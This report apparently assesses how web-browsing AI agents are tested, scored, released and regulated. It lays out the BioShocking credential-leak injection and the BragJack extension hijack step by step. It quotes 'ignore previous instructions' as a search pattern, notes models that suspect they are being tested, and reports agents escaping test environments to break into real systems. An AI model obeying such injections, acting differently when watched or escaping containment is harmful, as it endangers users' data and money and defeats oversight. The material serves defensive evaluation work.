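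WebJudge graded the first three agents more strictly than the human graders did, and the fourth more leniently. A buyer who relied on WebJudge would rank Claude 4.5 second, while the human graders ranked it last.

A judge's accuracy can also drop sharply on an agent it has not evaluated before. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebJudge matched only 64 per cent of these verdicts, and it passed 40 per cent of the runs that people had marked as failures. The researchers' own judge, which looks for evidence of each requirement separately, passed 8 per cent of those runs. It also lowered a GPT-5 agent's score on the benchmark from 62.0 to 48.6 per cent.

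Human reviewers make mistakes too. When Rosset and colleagues showed the reviewers their judge's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts, nearly always from pass to fail. Most had presumably missed a mistake, though some may have deferred to the judge.

In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic gave the same 104 finished runs to 11 different judges to isolate the judge's effect on the score. The strictest judge passed 62.5 per cent of the runs and the most lenient 83.7 per cent. He recommends asking a judge for a score from 0 to 100, running it three times and taking the median. This makes the result steadier, but it discards a single low score even when that score reflects a real mistake, such as a price limit typed as $20,000 instead of $2,000. Zunic accepts that loss. For purchases, sending split verdicts to a person would be safer.

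### When 85 per cent agreement is worse than chance

A judge and a human reviewer will agree on most runs if both of them fail nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its number of passes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

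Zhang and colleagues report how often ClawBench's judge matched a human reviewer for two models, each with 153 runs. They give only pass rates and agreement rates, but we can calculate the rest from these.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed the run | 0 | 47 |
| Only the judge passed it | 10 | 4 |
| Only the human passed it | 13 | 6 |
| Both failed it | 130 | 96 |
| Agreement (pₒ) | 85.0% | 93.5% |
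| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Kappa | −0.08 | 0.85 |

For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 of the 153 runs, the human passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, they never passed the same run. The agreement expected by chance is (10/153 × 13/153) + (143/153 × 140/153), or 0.861, slightly higher than the actual 0.850. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the human on 140 runs, ten more than the real judge did.

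The judge and the human gave GPT-5.4 similar overall scores, 6.5 and 8.5 per cent, so the totals do not show that the judge apparently passed the wrong runs. A mismatch this complete might also be a clerical error, for example if the two sets of verdicts came from different batches of runs. The paper refers readers to an appendix for an audit of four models, but that appendix covers only the blocking of requests. The team has released its recordings, so an outsider could settle the question by regrading 23 runs.

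The judge did much better on Sonnet 4.6, the model it runs on. The totals show no sign of favouritism, since the judge passed 51 of Sonnet's runs and the human passed 53. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, checked for favouritism more directly by having a second judge from another company regrade the runs. The second judge was no stricter than the one from the agent's own model family.

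Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common passes are. If the judge and the human had agreed on just one pass for GPT-5.4, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have risen from −0.08 to 0.01. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and Rosset and colleagues measured a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57 between them. Testers should therefore publish all four counts for each agent, and preferably for each site. In *Hippo* (2026), a judge that looked for lucky successes matched every retained human label on a shopping site but only 84.6 per cent on a map site.

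### Faulty checks and faulty tasks

A program that checks results gives consistent verdicts, but it can also repeat the same mistake. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 tasks in four configurations. In each configuration, they found that 9 to 14 of the runs marked as failures had succeeded, and correcting these verdicts raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. Some answers were right but in the wrong format, and in other runs the program had missed a change the agent made to the site.

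Such errors can also distort comparisons between settings. In one configuration, raising the step limit from 15 to 25 appeared to reduce the number of tasks the agent completed from 49 to 43. After correction, the drop was from 58 to 57.

Gan and colleagues rechecked only failures, so their corrections could only raise a score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that WebArena's text matching overstated performance by 5.2 per cent. An audit therefore needs a random sample of both passes and failures.

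The auditors also have to agree on what counts as success. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) concludes that rule-based checks tend to understate it. On its WebArena runs, the rule-based checks passed 30.8 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts and human experts passed 55.1 per cent, according to Xue and colleagues. But Rosset and colleagues used their own guidelines to regrade 30 runs that the benchmark's experts had passed, and failed 8 of them. Generous human grading may therefore explain some of the 24-point gap.

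The checklist in Zhu and colleagues has separate checks for whether a pass means that the agent completed the task and whether completing the task requires the ability under test. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults of the first kind and seven of the second. τ-bench, the simulated airline desk, includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o did. Likewise, if the check on the train booking only confirmed that no ticket was bought, an agent that had crashed would pass.

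*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks to repair the benchmark. It clarified vague instructions, replaced loose text matching and checked the site's stored data after tasks meant to change it. For the one agent tested, this reduced runs wrongly marked as failures by about 11 per cent.

A benchmark designer can test the grader before testing any agent:

- A person or a script completes each task correctly, by at least two routes where possible. Every run should pass.
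- The designer submits runs with planted mistakes, such as the wrong Friday or a second ticket. Every run should fail.
- An agent that does nothing attempts every task. Any pass needs an explanation.

### Tasks the model has already met

Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15 per cent of WebVoyager's tasks have answers a model may already know or could find with a simple search, such as a film's release date. A tester can detect much of this by asking the model the same questions without a browser.

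State-changing tasks, such as placing an order, are less exposed because a model can't complete them just by knowing facts. But a model may have learned the route through a particular test site, and a developer can tune the harness to the tasks. Müller describes a coding agent that repeatedly changed Browser Use's harness and reran the benchmark. He says most of the time he spent on its results went to rejecting changes that suited only a single task. He also kept some tasks out of the loop and saw improvements on older datasets. But the published 97 per cent covers all 300 tasks. A separate score for tasks the loop had never used would be more convincing.

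The best check is to write new tasks of the same kind and have people confirm that they are about as difficult as the old ones. If an agent passes 90 per cent of the published train-booking tasks but only 70 per cent of the new ones, its published score is probably due in part to practice on the published tasks.

Some developers encrypt their tasks, as Browser Use does with another of its benchmarks to keep the tasks out of training data. Encryption stops automatic collection from the web, but the harness has to send each task in readable form to the company that runs the model. Developers who want to keep tasks secret therefore also need the company to agree not to keep them or train on them.

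### Websites that change between runs

Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47 per cent no longer worked or had outdated recorded solutions. WebVoyager has more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of them now in the past. Developers have replaced these dates in different ways, often without explaining how. The choice of date changes the difficulty, because a later date may take more clicks to reach in a calendar. Akkil and colleagues instead generate dates a set number of days after the test, so that a hotel stay, for example, begins 20 days later.

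The location an agent browses from can also affect its WebVoyager score. The sports site ESPN may leave ice hockey off its home page in some countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to deal with a cookie notice first. Many published WebVoyager results do not include the location.

Copied sites change far less than live ones but can still lose parts. In *Web$hell* (2026), the researchers had to leave out 23 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because they could no longer download the copy of Wikipedia those tasks needed.

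To compare two agents fairly on live sites, a tester should alternate between them on each task, from the same location and within a few hours. If both agents fail a task, a person should try it the same day to check whether it is still possible. The tester should also keep full recordings. ServiceNow's software for WebArena-Verified can regrade old runs from their logs, so correcting the grader later doesn't require visiting the site again.

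### Choices left to the developer

A developer can raise a score without changing the model, for example by leaving out tasks. According to Steel, the company Kura reported 87 per cent on WebVoyager after removing 41 of the 643 tasks as invalid or blocked by sign-in problems. If its agent had failed all 41, its score on the full set would have been about 81 per cent. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, but the decision to exclude them should come before the test and apply to every agent.

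Retries can raise a score more. In Zunic's test, GPT-5.5 completed about 89 of 106 tasks (84 per cent) in each run, but it completed 104 (98 per cent) at least once in five runs. He recommends reporting the best of several runs, which has the same drawback as pass@k for state-changing tasks.

The harness and browser also affect the result. Princeton HAL's Online-Mind2Web leaderboard has two entries for GPT-5 at the same reasoning setting, with scores of 42.3 and 32.0 per cent. The harness can change an agent's resistance to attack by even more. Müller lists "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" among his company's additions, so part of his agent's score probably reflects an ability to avoid bot detection.

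Even careful evaluators make accounting mistakes. On October 5, 2026, Princeton HAL disclosed that its software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost and token count (the amount of text processed) for only some entries. Princeton did not mention any effect on success rates. The error could still mislead a buyer comparing the two GPT-5 entries, which are listed at $171 and $736, a ratio of about four to one. If only the more expensive entry is wrong, the true ratio is about two to one, and if only the cheaper one is wrong, it is nearly nine to one. Princeton had not yet recalculated the figures when it posted the notice. Comparing the logged totals with the model supplier's bill would catch an error like this.

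### Agents that suspect a test

A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user. The output of some recent models includes remarks that they may be being tested. These remarks make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about ordinary use, although they do not show that the models change their behaviour.

Tests of web agents contain many clues that they are tests, such as a replica shop with a made-up name, a new and empty customer email account, and a payment card that never works. A tester can give the agent the same task in an obviously artificial version and a more natural one, with an ordinary-looking mailbox and order history, and compare how often it breaks a rule. If it skips the manager's approval in 2 per cent of the artificial runs and 9 per cent of the natural ones, the artificial test understates how often it breaks this rule. If the rates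 are equal, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Its written reasoning can only partly settle this, because a clue can affect a model's behaviour without being mentioned there. The tester should also compare the results with records from a small, supervised trial in which real users have agreed to take part.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

An evaluator should publish enough for a stranger to repeat the test or find a mistake in it:

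- the model, harness, browser mode, reasoning setting, step limit and active safeguards, with version numbers;
- the dates and location of the runs, and how the evaluator treated bot checks and broken sites;
- every task removed, with the reason, and the score with those tasks counted as failures;
- the number of runs and retries, including configurations that the evaluator tried and did not report;
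- the verdict on each task, the judge's model and instructions, and the four counts comparing it with human graders;
- who paid for the test, and whether a new run could replace a failed one.

To keep the test working, the evaluator should keep secret a set of tasks with their answers, and any attack that still works against a product. An independent auditor should be able to see all of this material, since otherwise no outsider could discover that a secret task was faulty. After a fixed period, the evaluator can publish the old tasks and replace them with new ones, running the same agents once on both sets to make scores from before and after the change comparable.

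Recordings of runs are the best evidence for a verdict, but they also reveal the tasks and often the solutions. Princeton HAL encrypts its recordings and publishes instructions for decrypting them. Anyone can then check a run, and software that collects training data from the web is unlikely to read the recordings by accident. Encryption would not stop a developer who wanted to train on the tasks, so recordings of the secret set should go only to the auditor.

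## Setting a pass mark and deciding on release

An attack success rate of 0.5 per cent might be acceptable for an agent that compares train fares for a thousand people, but it is much more worrying for one that reads the email of ten million. A pass mark therefore has to account for how many people will use the agent, how often they will encounter the hazard, and what a faulty or hijacked agent can access.

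### From failure rates to expected harm

Engineers combine these quantities by multiplying them:

expected harm per day = N × h × f × s

N is the number of tasks a day, h is the chance that a task meets the hazard, f is the chance that the agent fails on such a task, and s is the average severity of a failure, for instance in pounds lost.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does a million tasks a day, 1 per cent of them involve a hostile page, and 0.5 per cent of those end in a hijacking. That makes 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 50 hijackings a day. At an assumed average loss of £200 each, they would cost £10,000 a day.

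The formula works for ordinary mistakes too. If the same agent buys something in 10 per cent of its tasks and gets 1 per cent of the purchases wrong, it makes 1,000 wrong purchases a day, twenty times the number of hijackings. Many of those buyers could get a refund, whereas a hijacking might expose a whole mailbox. Developers should therefore calculate each kind of harm separately.

The daily figure is also an average over time, and hijackings are likely to come in bursts because every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses. Fifty a day is 18,250 a year, and most of them could happen in the week after an attacker finds wording that works. A developer needs to be able to respond to such a burst, for example by switching off payments for all users within an hour.

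### How common hostile pages are

The hardest input to estimate is h. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and removed innocent uses, such as articles about the subject. That left 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. If a task involved reading 30 pages picked at random from the archive, at most 0.024 per cent of tasks would meet an injection. With that figure, the formula gives about 1.2 hijackings a day instead of 50.

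Few of these injections were attempts at theft. The largest group were instructions to produce rubbish, such as random numbers, and many others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the full collection, which included finds from two other search services, were requests for secrets. The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models summarising the pages. Closed-source models followed the injections in 0.6 per cent of runs, and small open models did so in 4.2 per cent. The first figure is close to the illustrative 0.5 per cent, but summarising a page is much simpler than operating a browser.

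The count of 8 in a million is a lower bound because the archive has little from social media or pages behind a login, and because a site can show its injection only to AI agents. Attacks can also arrive outside web pages. Zenity Labs' August attacks on five browser agents used ordinary content such as an email or a calendar invitation, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. A user's exposure also depends on which sites they visit. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites overall, but higher rates on shopping and job sites, even among the popular ones.

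The threat is also growing. Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Google judged most to be crude experiments or pranks, but by the summer there were signs of more serious intent. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

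An attacker can raise h quickly. If 1 per cent of an agent's tasks involve the same page on a rail site, one hostile review there raises h from almost nothing to 1 per cent in an afternoon. Developers should therefore do the calculation twice, once with the measured rate and once assuming a hostile post on the page their users visit most.

### What a clean test run proves

A tester who sees no failures cannot set f to zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

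(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. An agent that fails once in 100 trials on average would still complete 300 without a failure about one time in 20. If the agent fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, or 1.6 per cent for 300 trials.

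A developer can also use the rule to calculate how much testing a pass mark requires. The figures in the table are for a developer who will accept one hijacking a day, assuming as before that the agent encounters a hostile page in 1 per cent of tasks.

| Tasks a day | Tasks that meet a hostile page | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 300 |
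| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The trials have to be independent. In Anthropic's September test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Attempts in the same environment have a lot in common, so it is safer to count environments than attempts. This gives an upper limit of 2.7 per cent on the share of environments in which at least one of ten such attempts would succeed. Treating the attempts as 1,100 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.27 per cent on the success rate of a single attempt.

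A more serious problem is that the rule assumes future cases will resemble those in the test. That is reasonable for ordinary bookings if the tester samples them from real use, but an adaptive attacker looks for cases the test missed. If an agent obeys only one hostile wording in 10,000, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it, perhaps by automated search, can put it on every page, and the agent will fail on close to 100 per cent of those pages. This is why CAISI's new attacks succeeded so much more often than the published ones against the same agent.

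A pass mark for hijacking should specify the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks and how much effort goes into the test attacks. It should also come with harness checks that limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Requirements by level of access

The more an agent can do, the more evidence a developer should need before releasing it. The table below is a proposal based on the experiments and browser inspections in the earlier sections, not an existing standard. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels listed above it.

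| Access | Tests | Design checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | Repeated success on look-up tasks; planted text that tries to change the answer; sites that ask for personal details | A browser without the user's cookies; no access to files on the computer; limits on the addresses the agent can open |
| Acting while logged in | Completion under policy; harmful and legitimate requests; adaptive attacks with repeated attempts; pop-ups and clicks that fail | Access only to the sites and accounts the task needs; no reading of password fields; logs from which an outsider can reconstruct a hijacking |
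| Sending messages | Attacks that aim to send out private data or defraud other people; messages to the wrong person | Confirmation that shows the real recipient and text; a limit on messages per hour; a warning when the text contains data from another site |
| Paying | pass^8 on purchases; a count of wrong purchases; counterfeit and manipulative shops; trials of whether people notice a wrong amount | A spending limit that the harness enforces; confirmation of each payment or of a specific plan; a clear way to cancel |

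The level depends on what the harness lets the agent do, regardless of what the user asks for. An agent that only compares fares still belongs at the second level if it runs in a browser signed in to the user's email. Importing cookies into a separate browser also moves the product up a level.

A good test score should not make up for a failed design check. If the harness lets the agent pay any amount to anyone, a pass^8 of 99 per cent on honest shops does not measure what happens on a dishonest one.

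The table leaves out numerical thresholds because they depend on the buyer. For example, a company that expects its agent to make 200 purchases a month might accept at most one wrong purchase in that time, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. By the rule of three, the agent would have to complete 600 trial purchases without an error to show that it meets this limit. The rule applies here because the company is measuring ordinary mistakes, provided that the trial purchases resemble its real ones.

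The levels are fairly crude. An agent that only reads public pages could still do serious harm by telling someone the wrong dose of a medicine, and a message to a colleague is less risky than a post to a thousand strangers. A committee could split the levels further, but that would require more tests.

### One pass mark or several stages

A single pass mark is simple to check. Every developer has to reach the same number, and nobody can renegotiate it after seeing the score. But a product with ten thousand users has to meet the same standard as one with ten million, and if the test misses a flaw, every user is exposed to it on the first day.

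In a staged release, the developer starts with few users or limited access and expands as evidence comes in. This keeps N small while f is uncertain. Under the assumptions in the rule-of-three table, 300 clean trials would be enough to support a release of 10,000 tasks a day, but not a million a day.

Companies already release web agents in stages. Google limited the number of users by offering auto browse on its more expensive plans first, but subscribers to those plans are not necessarily better at spotting a hijacked agent. Microsoft gave customers more control over Copilot Cowork, because an administrator had to enable browser use and could try it on a few accounts first. According to AI Central's *open sesame*, Claude in Chrome has had more than seven million downloads, which is too many for a trial even if many of the people who downloaded it rarely use it.

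A small release can reveal ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor way to measure hijacking. Suppose users in a pilot complete 100,000 tasks and report no hijackings. At the archive's rate of 0.024 per cent, the agent would have encountered an injection in only about 24 of those tasks. By the rule of three, it could still obey up to about 12 per cent of injections. The developer therefore has to bring in attackers, by paying outsiders for reports of flaws and having a hired team attack test accounts in the pilot.

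The two approaches can work together if each stage has its own pass mark, which the developer publishes before the stage begins. For example:

1. Hired attackers and the developer's own staff use the agent with fictional accounts, at every level of access.
2. A few thousand volunteers use it to read public pages and to act on a short list of sites.
3. The volunteers can send messages and make payments, with low limits.
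4. Anyone can use it, with messages and payments off until the user turns them on.

The developer should also publish which results would move the product back a stage. Otherwise, commercial pressure will tend to move it only forward.

### Two weaknesses that came to light after release

In June 2026, the security company LayerX described an attack called BioShocking that worked on five browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, and on Claude's Chrome extension.

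1. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page.
2. The puzzle rejects 4 as the answer to 2 + 2 and accepts 5, so the agent concludes that wrong answers win the game.
3. The puzzle tells the agent to open a page called "/code" and copy the text there. The link redirects to the user's work files on GitHub, where the user is signed in.
4. The agent copies login credentials from those files and enters them into the game.

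Mascellino (2026) notes in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the test used a harmless text file. The test shows that all six agents could fall for the trick, but not how often they would. A detector of hostile text might well miss the trick. But an agent solving a puzzle has no reason to open a code repository, so a harness that limited it to the sites needed for the task would have stopped the attack at the third step. LayerX recommends such limits, along with confirmation before an agent reads anything from a signed-in account.

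LayerX had reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 20, 2025, to OpenAI and three smaller companies ten days later, and to Anthropic in January. OpenAI fixed it. Anthropic tried to, but LayerX says the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never replied. For eight months, Perplexity knew about the flaw while people using its Comet browser were unknowingly exposed to it.

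The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, an attack published in September that used a browser extension rather than a hostile page. The agent software in each browser accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Researchers at Forever Security built an extension with two common permissions, to alter web pages and to change network traffic. The extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands as if it were the developer. It could control the agent on Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. On Chrome, it could read the user's files and switch on the camera and microphone.

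The attack works only if the user has installed the malicious extension, and the researchers did not report any real attacks. For this hazard, h is the share of users with such an extension, which surveys of hostile pages don't measure. Hijacking tests with planted text would not have found the weakness, because it lay in how the browser determined which sources to accept commands from.

Google fixed Chrome's version of the flaw in January, and the researcher Gal Weizman described it publicly in March. Microsoft fixed Edge on July 2. Much the same method worked on all five products, so when someone publishes a flaw in one web agent, the developers of the others should test for it straight away.

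LayerX and Forever Security sell security products and gain from alarming findings. But their demonstrations are specific enough for others to check, and the fixes by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft suggest the flaws were real.

### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

Incident reports are difficult to interpret without knowing how much people used the product, a point Pan and colleagues make about AI systems generally. Ten hijackings in ten million tasks is a rate a thousand times lower than ten in ten thousand. Developers should publish the number of tasks at each level of access alongside the number of incidents.

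Incident reports will also undercount hijackings, because many users never notice them. A developer can partly correct for this by testing the released product every day, using its own test accounts on hostile pages it owns. If the attack success rate jumps from 0 to 20 per cent overnight, the developer can find out that something has broken before any user complains.

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system is no longer valid once the model, instructions or tools change, and that developers should document every change and retest the parts it affects. A web agent needs the full set of tests after a change of model or browser mode, but a smaller update might need only a short set of tasks and known attacks. Developers should also repeat the adaptive attacks every few months, even if the agent hasn't changed, because attackers will have learned more by then.

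Security fixes need particularly careful retesting. Arghire, in SecurityWeek, described another flaw reported by LayerX, which let other extensions give commands to Claude's extension. Anthropic's fix added checks for extensions running in "standard" mode, but according to LayerX, an attacker could switch to "privileged" mode without the user being asked or told. Repeating the original attack would have suggested that the fix worked, so a retest should include variations by someone who knows how the fix works and is trying to get around it.

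Some weaknesses will not have a quick fix, so before release the developer should state what would lead it to withdraw all or part of the product. One possible condition is that an outsider demonstrates an attack that takes money or private data, and the developer has no effective fix within 14 days. The condition should apply even if the developer rejects the report, since Perplexity closed a report of an attack that had worked on its browser. The levels of access make partial withdrawal possible. For example, an agent that can no longer make payments can still find the cheapest train, and the user can buy the ticket.

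Withdrawing a feature helps only if it closes the route that the attacker used. Dispatch lets users send work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop app. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed in November that a malicious extension could use it to run code on the user's computer, or even on a second computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine. After withdrawing a feature, a developer should try the same attack on the remaining ones.

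### The argument over waiting

Kohlbrenner warned that browser agents were not ready for the public. His main concern was agents in browsers that hold the user's credentials. He told the University of Washington that even a fairly savvy user should not trust them, though he concedes they may become safe in time. His colleague Franziska Roesner says companies are releasing these products because of competitive pressure.

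The programmer Simon Willison expects the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed", according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. He finds it hard to imagine that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection would be a good idea.

Developers answer that complete protection may never come. OpenAI treats prompt injection as a long-term problem that calls for fast patches, continuous testing and several layers of defence, according to CyberGuy's *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. The same article cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Gavish (2026) likewise says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem a company solves once and leaves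 behind. If they are right, waiting for a complete solution could mean never releasing a web agent. A limited release also lets developers find and fix weaknesses that their own tests missed.

BioShocking and BragJack partly support this argument. Outsiders found both by attacking products that people could already use, and several companies then fixed them. But four of the six companies that received the BioShocking report did nothing that LayerX could see, so exposure to attack doesn't guarantee better defences. Developers could also have learned much of this before release by inviting the same researchers to attack a private version. And the argument supports only limited release, which is hard to reconcile with seven million downloads.

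Willison's standard is stricter than the one people apply to email, which they use despite constant fraud. The comparison is imperfect because email fraud usually has to fool a person, while an agent can be hijacked when its user has done nothing wrong. Kohlbrenner's objection is harder to answer, but it applies only to agents with access to the user's accounts. The Washington team found that agents with fewer permissions were generally safer. A developer could accept his objection and still release an agent that reads public pages in an empty browser, while limiting account access to volunteers.

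A trial with volunteers can still harm people who never agreed to take part, for example if a hijacked agent sends phishing emails to everyone in a volunteer's address book. A developer testing messaging on real users should therefore start by letting the agent write only to other volunteers.

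## Who could make testing a requirement

A developer can publish strict conditions for releasing or withdrawing a web agent and then ignore them. Enforcing those conditions requires someone outside the company who can refuse the product, fine its maker or cut off its income. Public bodies have published a lot about agents since the start of 2026, but most of it is voluntary, and very little of it includes a test that a web agent could fail.

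### What US agencies have issued

CAISI began in January 2026 with its request for information. It asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as one that buys train tickets, but not an ordinary chatbot. Its questions included how to assess the security of a particular agent, what a model's developer should tell companies that build agents on it, and how well an agent's unwanted actions can be reversed. These are the right questions for a standard, but CAISI didn't answer them in the document.

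The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. On the project's home page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" and mentions security evaluations to inform "consumer comparison". If such comparisons were published, buyers would not have to rely on developers' own figures. The page does not specify any tests, products or dates.

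The nearest thing to a set of requirements is NIST's project on control overlays. An overlay is a selection from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, adapted to one kind of system. Organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but a year later *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. Although the overlays are voluntary, they could eventually have more influence than that suggests, because US agencies already have to choose controls from the catalogue for their own systems and could pass the requirements on to suppliers.

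That project has a new title because President Trump signed an order on September 29 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now write "SI" for AI, and CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new term covers the same products and does not mean that they surpass human ability. NIST has left its older documents unchanged, and some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Searches for US guidance may therefore need both terms.

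In November, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and proposes standard terms. NIST (2026) told subscribers that the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and is meant to inform later standards. The taxonomy doesn't set a test that agents must pass, but shared terms could stop laboratories from using the word "adaptive" for very different attackers. Comments are due by December 18, 2026, and benchmark designers could use them to ask that the final version distinguish an attacker who writes one review from one who controls the whole site.

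The October guidance on incidents has limited relevance to web agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It followed a summer in which, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), several companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. However, their definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An agent that evades its spending limit of its own accord could count, but if an injection in a hostile review leads it to do so, the agencies would not treat the injection as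 the primary cause of a control incident.

Some of the practices, such as limiting an agent to approved sites and building a way to stop it quickly, would still suit a web agent. The agencies also encourage companies to bring in independent auditors. But the document sets no pass mark, and a developer faces no penalty for ignoring it.

### Whether CAISSI could do the testing

CAISI has relevant experience. It showed that new attacks could hijack an agent that resisted the published ones. But its position is weak, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now acting director. The center has stopped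 publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would be of little use to buyers unless the center published its test results. Unpublished results can help developers fix faults in web agents, but they can't help anyone choose between products.

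The story contrasts this with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISSI has no comparable powers over web agents. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

### How EU law would reach a browser agent

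The European Union has binding laws that cover web agents, although legislators did not write them with web agents in mind. The AI Act applies to these products in three ways.

The first depends on the agent's use. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent sold for booking trains is not high-risk, but an employer who uses it to sort job applications may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a system. Article 15 then requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make the system go wrong, but it specifies no attack success rate. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027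 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

A second set of duties applies to the model inside the agent. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any "systemic" risks. These duties concern the model, so a developer could meet them and still leave serious faults in the harness.

The third is a transparency rule. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This could well cover an agent that writes to a landlord or a seller on the user's behalf. An inspector could run a narrow test, which a web agent could clearly fail, by having the agent send such a message and reading what arrives.

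Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC took on that work for high-risk AI, and its delays were a major reason for postponing the duties. A weak test in a harmonised standard would do more damage than one in an American guideline, because passing it would give the developer some legal protection.

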